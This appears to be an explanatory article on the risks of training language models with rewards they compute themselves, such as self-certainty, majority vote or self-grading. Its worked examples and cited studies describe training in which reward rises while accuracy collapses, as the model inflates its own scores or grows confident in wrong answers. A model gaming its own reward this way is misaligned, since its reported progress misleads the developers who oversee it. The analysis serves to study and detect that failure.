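# Risks of training a model on signals it computes itself

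## How a model can supply its own reward

A self-computed signal is a training reward derived from the model being trained. It can be the model's confidence, the agreement among several of its answers, or a grade it gives its own work. Developers improve language models with reinforcement learning methods, which score each output and make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores usually come from outside the model, from answer keys, software tests or human judgement. Training on self-computed signals has several names, including reinforcement learning from internal feedback and label-free reinforcement learning.

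When a model supplies its own reward, the same parameters produce both the answers and the scores. Training adjusts those parameters to raise the scores, and the risk is that it can do this by changing how the model scores answers rather than by improving them.

### Policies and policy gradients

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the output is complete. The probability of a whole output $y$ is therefore a product:

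$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. A model viewed as a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt is called a *policy*.

The *reward* $r(x,y)$ is the number that training tries to make larger on average, and the *scorer* is whatever computation turns an output into a reward. Since the policy draws its outputs at random, training has to estimate which change in $\theta$ would raise the average. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the rule from which most current methods descend, under the name REINFORCE:

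$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The last factor is the direction in parameter space that makes the output $y$ more probable. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the step, and the baseline $b$ is typically an average of other rewards. The update makes an output more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. The baseline makes the estimate less noisy. It does not bias the update, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own outputs. Williams proved that, with a single learning rate, the average step equals $\alpha$ times the gradient of the expected reward. This kind of update is called a *policy gradient*.

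The proof relies on Williams's explicit assumption that the environment draws the reward for any given pair of input and output from a distribution that stays the same over time. An answer key meets this condition, but a reward computed from $\theta$ does not, because an update can change the reward for the same output to the same prompt.

Work on reasoning models often uses a variant called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, and the developers of the reasoning model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adopted it. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them all, and gives each one an advantage relative to the rest:

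$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage takes the place of $r - b$. It is an answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to one question earn 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the good answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. GRPO also clips the update, so that a batch stops pushing on a token once its probability has moved a set distance. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the procedure as comparing multiple answers to a single question. Only the differences within a group count, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales them. With a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the scores were 0.9 and 0.1 or 0.901 and 0.900. If the model's own confidence is the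 score, a very slight difference in it can therefore drive an update as large as the difference between a right answer and a wrong one.

Most of these methods can also include a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's distribution away from that of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from before the training began. The objective becomes

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

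The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.37. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04, which would make the penalty in this example about 0.015, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a default $\beta$ of 0.005.

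How much does such a penalty hold back? If the reward function stays fixed, the objective has a known solution, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, take as the start of their analysis:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Taken at face value, a $\beta$ of 0.04 means that a reward of 1 multiplies an output's weight by $e^{25}$, roughly seventy billion. A penalty of that size slows the policy's drift but does not keep it close to its starting point if the reward keeps pushing it in the same direction. The *DeepSeek-R1* developers also periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy, so the penalty no longer tied the policy to the original model. Lambert notes that many reasoning projects have turned the penalty off.

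### Three places a reward can come from

The simplest source of reward is an external check. For the prompt "What is 17 × 24?", a short program compares the final answer with 408 and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For a coding task, the program runs the code against tests. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Changing the model's parameters $\theta$ cannot change what the program returns for a given output.

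Many tasks have no such check. The usual substitute is a reward model, a separate network that developers train on people's comparisons between outputs. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the reward in standard reinforcement learning as a static piece of the environment, and the reward model takes over that role. It makes mistakes that a policy can learn to exploit, but developers usually freeze it, so an essay that scores 0.7 early in training still scores 0.7 later. Some developers retrain it between rounds, as *DeepSeekMath* did in one variant, but this training is separate and uses its own data. Updating the policy doesn't change the reward model's parameters.

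The remaining option is to let the trained model do the scoring. Then $\theta$ sets the policy that writes the output and also affects the scorer, either directly or through the samples that the scorer compares. The training signal may lack an *outside reference*, which is any part of the signal that the trained model cannot change, such as a known answer, the result of running a program or a human label.

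### Four kinds of self-computed signal

The differences among these signals lie mostly in what the scorer reads off the model.

The cheapest thing to read is the next-token probabilities, which the model has to compute anyway. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) puts the confidence rewards it studies into one general form: take some measure of confidence at each token, average it over the output, and perhaps transform the result. Zhao and colleagues use *self-certainty*. Let $p_t$ be the model's distribution for the token at position $t$, and let $U$ be the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Self-certainty is the divergence of $p_t$ from $U$, averaged over the $T$ tokens of the output:

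$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p_t\big)$$

With a toy vocabulary of two tokens, an even split scores 0, a split of 0.9 to 0.1 scores 0.51, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 scores 1.61. There is no ceiling, since the score keeps growing as the probability of the unlikely token shrinks towards zero. Another option is negative entropy:

$$r(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p_t), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v)$$

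The same three splits score −0.69, −0.33 and −0.06, with a maximum of 0 when one token has all the probability. Some versions sum the entropies instead of averaging them, so every further token with any uncertainty lowers the reward, which favors short outputs. With an average, a long run of near-certain tokens reduces the effect of the uncertain ones. A cruder signal is the probability of the output itself, $r(x,y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which was 0.36 in the three-token example above and also tends to fall with length.

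Agreement among samples needs several outputs for each prompt. The *majority-vote reward* is 1 for outputs whose final answer is the most common among the model's own samples, and 0 otherwise. With $a_i$ for the final answer of output $i$:

$$r_i = \mathbf{1}\big[a_i = \hat a\big], \qquad \hat a = \text{the most common answer among } a_1,\dots,a_G$$

Majority voting gives an attempt a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. If four attempts at 17 × 24 end in 408, 408, 398 and 408, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1. If they end in 398, 398, 408 and 398, only the correct attempt earns 0. The reward doesn't use the policy's probabilities, but it still depends on $\theta$ because the policy generates the answers being counted. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) points out that voting requires a single canonical answer per prompt, which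 rules out essays and most conversation. A softer version groups outputs by meaning and rewards each with its group's share of the samples. In the first example, each 408 would earn 0.75 and the 398 would earn 0.25.

A written grade works for essays too. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, had a model write four candidate responses to a prompt and then prompted the same model to mark each one out of 5, for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, with a short justification before the score. They sampled three such evaluations and averaged them:

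$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} s_k, \qquad s_k \sim \pi_\theta\big(\cdot \mid \text{marking instructions}, x, y\big)$$

Marks of 4, 5 and 4 average to a reward of 4.33. The next step paired the best- and worst-marked of the four responses and trained the model to favour the better-marked one. It used direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs, rather than a policy gradient. With either method, the model would be training on marks it gave itself.

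The last kind starts from a text that the developers already have, such as a reference answer $y^*$. The model writes out some reasoning $z$ about the question, and the scorer reads off how probable the reference answer is after that reasoning:

$$r(x,z) = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

If the reference answer "408" has probability 0.7 after one line of reasoning and 0.2 after another, the first line earns more reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reward sources, separates this kind of reward from those based on confidence and agreement because the reference answer is external evidence. That makes it the best grounded of the four. It still belongs with the others because only the answer's text is fixed. The reward comes from the trained model's own probabilities, so it can rise even when the reasoning is unchanged.

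### Where the idea came from, and why developers want it

Learning from one's own predictions is an old idea in classification. *Self-Training* (2022), a survey, counts it among the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data. A classifier is trained on the labelled examples, labels some of the rest, and is trained again on both. Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), trained a classifier on the ordinary loss for labelled examples plus a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, on the entropy of its predictions for unlabelled ones. Lee, in *Pseudo-Label* (2013), had a neural network treat its own most probable class as the true label, and described this as in effect the same as entropy minimisation. But pseudo-labelling holds the target fixed while the prediction moves towards it, whereas entropy minimisation, as *A Simple Semi-Supervised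 Learning Framework for Object Detection* (2020) observes, sends the gradient through the target too. This difference also matters for language models.

All this work still used some real labels. Besides giving the model a starting point, they made it possible to turn off the self-computed term when it was no use. Grandvalet and Bengio expected their penalty to help when the classes are well separated. In one experiment they drew the class boundary through the middle of each cluster, so that the unlabelled data carried no useful information. They chose $\lambda$ by cross-validation, which tests each setting on labelled examples held back from training, and the selected value was close to zero. The resulting classifier was about as good as one trained on labels alone.

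Yuan and colleagues introduced self-grading to large language models in January 2024, starting from a small set of human-written examples. In 2025, many new methods rewarded confidence or agreement with the majority vote, using no labels in the reinforcement learning. In later systems, the model generates the problems as well as the rewards. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (October 2026) still described the question of when label-free training works as unsettled.

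Rewards that a model computes itself are attractive partly because they cost less. According to Zhao and colleagues, training a reward model takes large numbers of human comparisons, rewarding mathematics takes expert solutions, and rewarding code takes full test suites and a place to run them. A confidence reward needs only a prompt. The other reason is that if models come to exceed people at some task, people may no longer be able to mark the work. Yuan and colleagues argue that human performance caps any reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve while the policy does. A model that marks its own work might get better at both the task and the marking. This shortage of supervision is already an obstacle in specialised fields, according to He and colleagues.

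These situations call for different amounts of caution, though. A developer who is trying to save money can still buy a few hundred labels to check how the training went, but one whose model has become too capable for any available grader to assess has to rely on the signal alone.

### What a rising score can mean

Suppose a model is given ten questions, each with two possible answers, and assigns its favoured answer a probability of 0.6 every time. It is then trained with a reward for confidence, and afterwards it assigns its favoured answer a probability of 0.9 on every question. Here are three ways this could have happened.

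| What training did | Favoured answer is right | Average confidence | Accuracy of sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the model three more answers | 6 of 10, then 9 of 10 | 0.6, then 0.9 | 52%, then 82% |
| Raised confidence only, in a model that was mostly right | 6 of 10, then 6 of 10 | 0.6, then 0.9 | 52%, then 58% |
| Raised confidence only, in a model that was mostly wrong | 4 of 10, then 4 of 10 | 0.6, then 0.9 | 48%, then 42% |

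The confidence column is the same in every row. Self-certainty and entropy are also the same, and with enough samples the average majority-vote reward is too, since the share of samples that agree also goes from 0.6 to 0.9. Someone who watches only the reward therefore can't tell which row describes the run. The lower two rows don't require the model to learn anything about the questions. Multiplying the scores from which the model computes its token probabilities by a constant of about 5.4 would produce those rows exactly. This wouldn't change the order of the answers, so a user who always takes the most probable answer would get the same ten answers as before.

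The middle row is a reason not to dismiss such training. Sampled accuracy rises by six points because the model now gives its better answer more often. In the bottom row, sampled accuracy falls, even though the change to the parameters and the reward curve are the same. He and colleagues also recorded an actual run in which the majority-vote reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

Knowing the right answer would distinguish the three rows, because in this simple setting the average probability of the right answer is the last column. When the model reasons before answering, the signal is ambiguous again, because that probability can rise without any improvement in the reasoning. Written grades have a similar problem, since an average grade may rise from 3 to 4 because the model writes better or because it grades more leniently.

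## How one update changes both the answers and the score

When a model scores its own outputs, the gradient of its average reward has two terms. The first makes high-scoring outputs more likely, and the second raises the scores of the outputs the model already produces.

### The two-term gradient

Leave the prompt out of the notation, and write the reward as $r_\theta(y)$, with a subscript because the scorer uses the model's parameters. Training tries to increase

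$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, r_\theta(y)$$

Both factors in the sum depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) + \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)$$

Since $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$, each sum is an average over the policy's own outputs:

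$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{choice term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y)\big]}_{\text{scorer term}}$$

The choice term is Williams's policy gradient. With an answer key, the scorer term is zero, so the choice term is the whole gradient. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the two-part formula for any average whose parameters appear both in the distribution and in the quantity being averaged. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) likewise adds the gradient of the reward when the reward depends on the policy's parameters.

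Reinforcement learning software normally follows only the choice term. It computes the scores for a batch, stores them as plain numbers and differentiates only $\log \pi_\theta$. A score treated as a constant is a *held score*, and programmers call the operation stop-gradient. Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as a held score in GRPO. How far holding the score takes the scorer out of the training depends on the reward, and the effect differs considerably among three simple rewards.

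### Log-probability as the reward

Let the reward be $r_\theta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y)$. The scorer term is then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

Probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of some outputs lowers the probability of others. Holding the score fixed during the update therefore loses nothing on average here.

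The score of a fixed output still changes, even though the scorer contributes no gradient of its own, because the scorer and the policy are the same function. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a wrong one with probability 0.6 and a right one with probability 0.4, and the model sets these probabilities through a single parameter, the log-odds of the wrong answer. One step along the choice term with a learning rate of 1 raises the wrong answer's probability from 0.6 to about 0.623. Its score rises from −0.51 to −0.47, while the right answer's score falls from −0.92 to −0.98.

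The average of $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ is the entropy with its sign reversed, so this training is entropy minimisation. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, derive a more general approximation for how one policy-gradient step changes the entropy of a single next-token choice:

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{a,a'}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^\top u(a')\big]$$

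Here $a$ and $a'$ are two independent draws of the token, $A$ is the advantage, $L$ is the log-probability minus its average, and $u = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Roughly, entropy falls when the tokens with high advantages already had high probability. If the reward is the log-probability itself, $A$ and $L$ are the same quantity, and the expectation becomes the squared length of the vector $\mathbb{E}[L(a)\,u(a)]$. A squared length can't be negative, so to this approximation entropy can only fall or stay the same.

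Formulas of this type describe a general tendency better than they predict what happens in a particular training run. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) measured changes in entropy and the covariance between log-probability and advantage that should govern them, and found only weak correlations between the two. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while practical training uses a different optimiser.

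A scorer term that is zero on average is still not zero in any particular batch. When the reference model is fixed, the log-ratio in the KL penalty, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, has the same gradient as $\log \pi_\theta$, so differentiating it directly adds only noise with a mean of zero. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, point out that some training code does this. In their small simulation, the noise made the divergence grow, probably because the parameters drifted at random. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the directly differentiated penalty on language models and expected it to act like no penalty at all. Instead, training became unstable at two of the four penalty weights they tried on Qwen2.5-7B and at three of the four on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

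### Probability as the reward

Now drop the logarithm and let the reward be $r_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta r_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = r_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

The scorer term equals the choice term for each output, so holding the score constant when differentiating halves the gradient without changing its direction. Doubling the learning rate would then give the same plain gradient step as differentiating through the score too.

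*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a method close to this. It is the softer version of majority voting, which rewards each output with its meaning cluster's share of the samples. That share estimates the model's probability of giving that answer. The average reward, $\sum_c p(c)^2$ over clusters $c$, is the chance that two independent samples agree. Half of its gradient comes from the sample that receives the reward and half from the sample it is compared with. Software can't differentiate a count, so the method follows only the first half, but both halves point in the same direction.

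The value of $\sum_c p(c)^2$ does not depend on which answer is correct. Zhang and colleagues still report that average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks rose from 30.7% to 48.1% for one 7-billion-parameter model. They also warn that a model could exploit the reward by becoming confident in frequent wrong answers. To guard against this, they train only on prompts where the entropy over meanings is neither very high nor very low. This excludes prompts on which the model is already nearly certain, but a prompt for which the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 could still pass the filter.

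### Self-certainty on a single token

Self-certainty depends only on the next-token distributions, and the model computes each one before the program draws a token from it. When the output is one token long, every sample therefore gets the same score. If that score is 0.51, the group mean is also 0.51 and every advantage is zero, so a policy gradient with a baseline never changes the model. GRPO's formula strictly gives zero divided by zero in this case, but implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which makes the result zero.

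Only the scorer term can raise the reward. A model computes its token probabilities from one raw number per token, called a logit. Writing $z_v$ for the logit of token $v$ and $V$ for the size of the vocabulary, the derivative works out as

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_v}\,\text{KL}\big(U \,\|\, p\big) = p(v) - \frac{1}{V}$$

Following this gradient raises the logit of every token that is already more probable than average and lowers the rest. The push grows as the model becomes more certain. With two tokens, the push on the favoured logit is 0.1 when the split is 0.6 to 0.4, and 0.49 when it is 0.99 to 0.01. By contrast, the push from negative entropy is about 0.10 at the first split and about 0.05 at the second, and it shrinks towards zero as the model nears certainty.

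Negative entropy also gives every one-token sample the same score, so training on it has no effect either when the score is held. But negative entropy and $\log \pi_\theta(y)$ both average to $-H$ over samples, so the two rewards define the same $J$, with the same gradient. Holding the score removes the entire gradient if the developer writes the reward as negative entropy, and none of it if the developer writes it as log-probability. Because the effect of holding the score depends partly on how the reward is written, it would be odd to rely on it as a safeguard.

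### Holding the score does not freeze the scorer

In longer outputs, self-certainty does differ between samples, because each token changes the distributions that follow. The choice term then favours tokens that lead to predictable text.

Suppose the vocabulary is A and B, outputs are two tokens long, and the model starts with A or B equally often. After A, its next-token split is 0.9 to 0.1, which has a self-certainty of 0.51. After B, the split is 0.6 to 0.4, which has a self-certainty of 0.02. The even split at the first position contributes 0, so outputs that start with A average 0.26 and outputs that start with B average 0.01. Policy-gradient training with held scores will make A more common. Suppose the probability of starting with A rises to 0.9 and the splits after the first token stay the same. The first position now has a self-certainty of 0.51 whichever token is drawn, so an output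 that starts with B scores 0.27. That is slightly more than the A outputs scored before training, even though training made B outputs much rarer.

A *scorer shift* occurs when training changes the score that the same output receives. Holding the score fixed in the gradient calculation doesn't prevent this. *DiCE* (2018), a paper on computing such gradients, describes how treating sampled costs as fixed removes their dependence on the parameters $\theta$, but this applies only within that calculation. The update still changes $\theta$, and the software computes the next batch of scores with the new $\theta$.

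The best argument for held scores is that they remove the incentive to raise every score in a group by the same amount. Such an update leaves the advantages unchanged, so the choice term does not reward it. Scores can then inflate only as a side effect of changing which outputs are likely. But the purpose of the training is to change which outputs are likely, and with a confidence reward it is hard to do that without also inflating the scores.

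The side effect also reaches prompts outside the batch. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) writes the change in the model's log-probabilities anywhere in any text as a sum over the training samples. Each sample's contribution depends on its reward and on how similar the model's internal representations of the two contexts are. Representations of distinct samples were fairly similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, where 1 means the vectors point the same way. Assuming such similarities are never negative, Tomihari proves that one component of the update always gives its largest boost to the token the model sampled, whatever the context. With positive rewards, this reinforces what the model already preferred.

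Models also become more confident when trained on rewards they don't compute themselves. Tomihari trained Pythia-2.8B with GRPO on scores from a separate, fixed reward model, and the entropy of the first token fell steadily. Zhao and colleagues also found that training on true answers raised self-certainty on a mathematics benchmark. Increased confidence is therefore an ordinary by-product of reinforcement learning and isn't by itself a sign of failure. It doesn't change the score an outside reward gives a particular output, but it does raise a self-computed reward.

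### Splitting a rise in reward

How much of an increase in reward comes from new outputs, and how much from new scoring? Call the parameters before training $\theta_0$ and those after it $\theta_1$. Scoring the new outputs with the old scorer gives a midpoint:

$$J(\theta_1) - J(\theta_0) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta_1}}[r_{\theta_0}] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta_0}}[r_{\theta_0}]}_{\text{behaviour part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta_1}}[r_{\theta_1} - r_{\theta_0}]}_{\text{scorer part}}$$

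The behaviour part is the difference in average score between the new and old outputs under the old scorer. The scorer part is the average change in the new outputs' scores when the new scorer replaces the old one. A developer who kept a copy of the original model can compute both.

In the earlier example, the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and the right one with probability 0.4. If the reward is the answer's own probability, the mean reward is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Training then moves the wrong answer to 0.8 and the right one to 0.2, which halves accuracy from 40% to 20% but raises the mean reward to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The old scorer would have given the new outputs a mean reward of 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. So 0.04 of the 0.16 rise comes from the change in the model's answers, and 0.12 comes from the change in the scorer.

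The same change in the policy looks different under other rewards:

| Reward | Before | New outputs, old scorer | After | Behaviour part | Scorer part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own probability | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.68 | +0.04 | +0.12 |
| Log-probability | −0.67 | −0.59 | −0.50 | +0.08 | +0.09 |
| Self-certainty | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0 | +0.20 |
| Answer key | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |

The log-probability row is consistent with the earlier result that its scorer term is zero. For this reward, the scorer part is $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\theta_1}}[\log \pi_{\theta_1} - \log \pi_{\theta_0}]$, which is the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. It is negligible for a tiny step but positive for a larger one, so it builds up over a run even though it contributes nothing to the gradient. For self-certainty on one token, the entire rise is scorer shift. In the two-token example with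 A and B, which uses a policy gradient, the mean reward rises from 0.13 to 0.49. Of that 0.36 rise, about 0.10 is behaviour and 0.26 is scorer shift.

These shares depend on whether the outputs or the scorer is changed first. If the scorer changes first in the own-probability example, the old outputs earn 0.56 under the new scorer, which makes the scorer part 0.04 and the behaviour part 0.12. The order determines which part includes the 0.08 that comes from the two changes together, as the model writes the wrong answer more often and also scores it higher. Averaging the two orders gives 0.08 for each part, in line with the equal terms in the gradient. The split is useful for finding scorer shift, but its exact percentages are not very meaningful.

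Subtracting the scorer part does not isolate real progress. In the example, the behaviour part is +0.04 while accuracy halves, because the old scorer gave 0.6 to the wrong answer and 0.4 to the right one, so moving towards the wrong answer raised the score. The first three rows of the table would be identical if the answer at 0.6 had been the right one. A positive behaviour part means that the new outputs score higher under the old scorer. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether the old scorer ranked right answers above wrong ones, and checking that requires an outside reference. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) makes a related distinction, using one metric for the error in self-estimated rewards and another for how strongly those rewards are coupled to the policy.

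Real runs are harder to interpret than the example because the outputs change so much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* tracked several confidence rewards over 100 training steps. Average self-certainty rose from 23.8 to between 30.6 and 36.2, compared with 24.5 for the ordinary GRPO baseline. Problem-solving did not improve to match. The outputs also shrank from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer. Some of the increase in self-certainty, though the averages don't show how much, could therefore come from short, repetitive text that would also have been predictable to the original model.

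### Direct optimisation against policy gradient

Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to comparing the two gradient terms directly. In one version, they made self-certainty the loss and optimised it directly. In the other, they used their normal method, which holds the self-certainty scores fixed and uses them to compute the advantages in GRPO. Automatic differentiation can't pass back through sampling, as Shah and colleagues note, so the direct version follows the scorer term and the normal version follows the choice term.

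Direct optimisation raised self-certainty quickly, while accuracy rose at first and then collapsed. The policy-gradient version stayed stable and ended with better accuracy. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to using self-certainty only as a relative weight between outputs, which gives the model less incentive to inflate its own certainty.

The mathematics above supports that explanation as far as it goes. The scorer term directly rewards inflating the score, and for self-certainty this effect strengthens as the model becomes more certain. The early rise in accuracy also fits, if the model was mostly right to begin with. Optimising confidence directly can also be useful. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Wang and colleagues with first observing that minimising an entropy loss alone can significantly improve reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*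 (2024), a survey, describes a project by Agarwal and colleagues that used entropy both as a loss on the model's own outputs and as a reward in REINFORCE.

But the two methods differ in more than which term the update follows. GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so a general increase in certainty doesn't make the updates larger, while a direct loss doesn't rescale them. GRPO also uses clipping. Petrenko and colleagues derive a bound under which clipping at 0.2, the value Zhao and colleagues used, lets entropy fall by at most 20% per update. This slows a collapse but doesn't rule it out, because 58 updates, the length of Zhao and colleagues' standard run on their smaller models, could in principle reduce entropy to a few millionths of its starting value. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that following the scorer term on self-certainty is dangerous, but much weaker evidence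 that following the choice term is safe.

Zhao and colleagues' other experiments support this. With the score held as usual, they trained Qwen2.5-3B using the log-probability of the whole output as the GRPO reward, which favours short outputs. Both accuracy and output length dropped sharply. When they divided the log-probability by length on Qwen2.5-1.5B, outputs instead grew too long and training became unstable. Even with self-certainty as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then deteriorated at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, and they had to reduce it to $1 \times 10^{-6}$.

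Later work also found collapse with self-certainty on other models. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) examined continued self-certainty optimisation in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. In the runs it reports, self-certainty kept increasing while validation accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, fell to zero.

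## What performative prediction says about where training settles

Asking which policies the training leaves unchanged once it reaches them helps show whether collapses like these are bad luck or where such training tends to end. The theory of performative prediction addresses this question for a related problem, in which a model's predictions change the data that developers later use to judge and retrain it.

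Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that predicts a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank can retrain on the new data, but the new model changes the data again. They work out when repeated retraining settles on a model and how good that model is.

### Stable models and optimal models

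In ordinary supervised learning, a model with parameters $\theta$ has a loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ on each data point $z$, and the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues let the distribution depend on the model. Their *distribution map* $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that appear once somebody puts the model $\theta$ to use. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

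$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ appears twice, and the *decoupled performative risk* separates its two roles:

$$\text{DPR}(\theta,\theta') = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta')\big]$$

The model $\theta$ shapes the data and the model $\theta'$ has to predict them. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, with every model judged on its own data. It is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data that it brought about:

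$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \text{DPR}(\theta,\theta), \qquad \theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \text{DPR}(\theta_{\text{PS}},\theta)$$

Retraining a stable model on the data it causes gives the same model back. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that stability is much easier to check than optimality. Checking stability takes data from only one model, whereas confirming an optimum means knowing how every other model would do on the data it would cause.

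### A coin that depends on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin. The model sees a feature $X$, which is either +1 or −1, and forecasts heads with probability $\frac{1}{2} + \theta X$. The coin then lands heads with probability

$$P(\text{heads} \mid X) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \mu X + \varepsilon\theta X$$

The number $\mu$ is the bias the coin would have without feedback from the forecast, and $\varepsilon$ is the strength of that feedback. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where heads counts as 1 and tails as 0.

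With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the best model without feedback would be $\theta = \mu = 0.20$, which forecasts 70% heads when $X$ is +1. But once somebody uses that forecast, the coin lands heads 74% of the time. Retraining moves $\theta$ to 0.24, then to 0.248, approaching $\mu/(1-\varepsilon) = 0.25$. At that value, the model forecasts 75% heads, which matches how often the coin lands heads, so retraining no longer changes $\theta$.

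The optimum is somewhere else. Working out the average loss gives

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \tfrac{1}{4} - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\varepsilon)\theta^2$$

which is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$, or about 0.33. The loss has two sources, the randomness of the coin and the error in the forecast, and the table separates them for $X = +1$:

| Model | $\theta$ | Forecast | Actual share of heads | Loss from the coin's randomness | Loss from a wrong forecast | Total |
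|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
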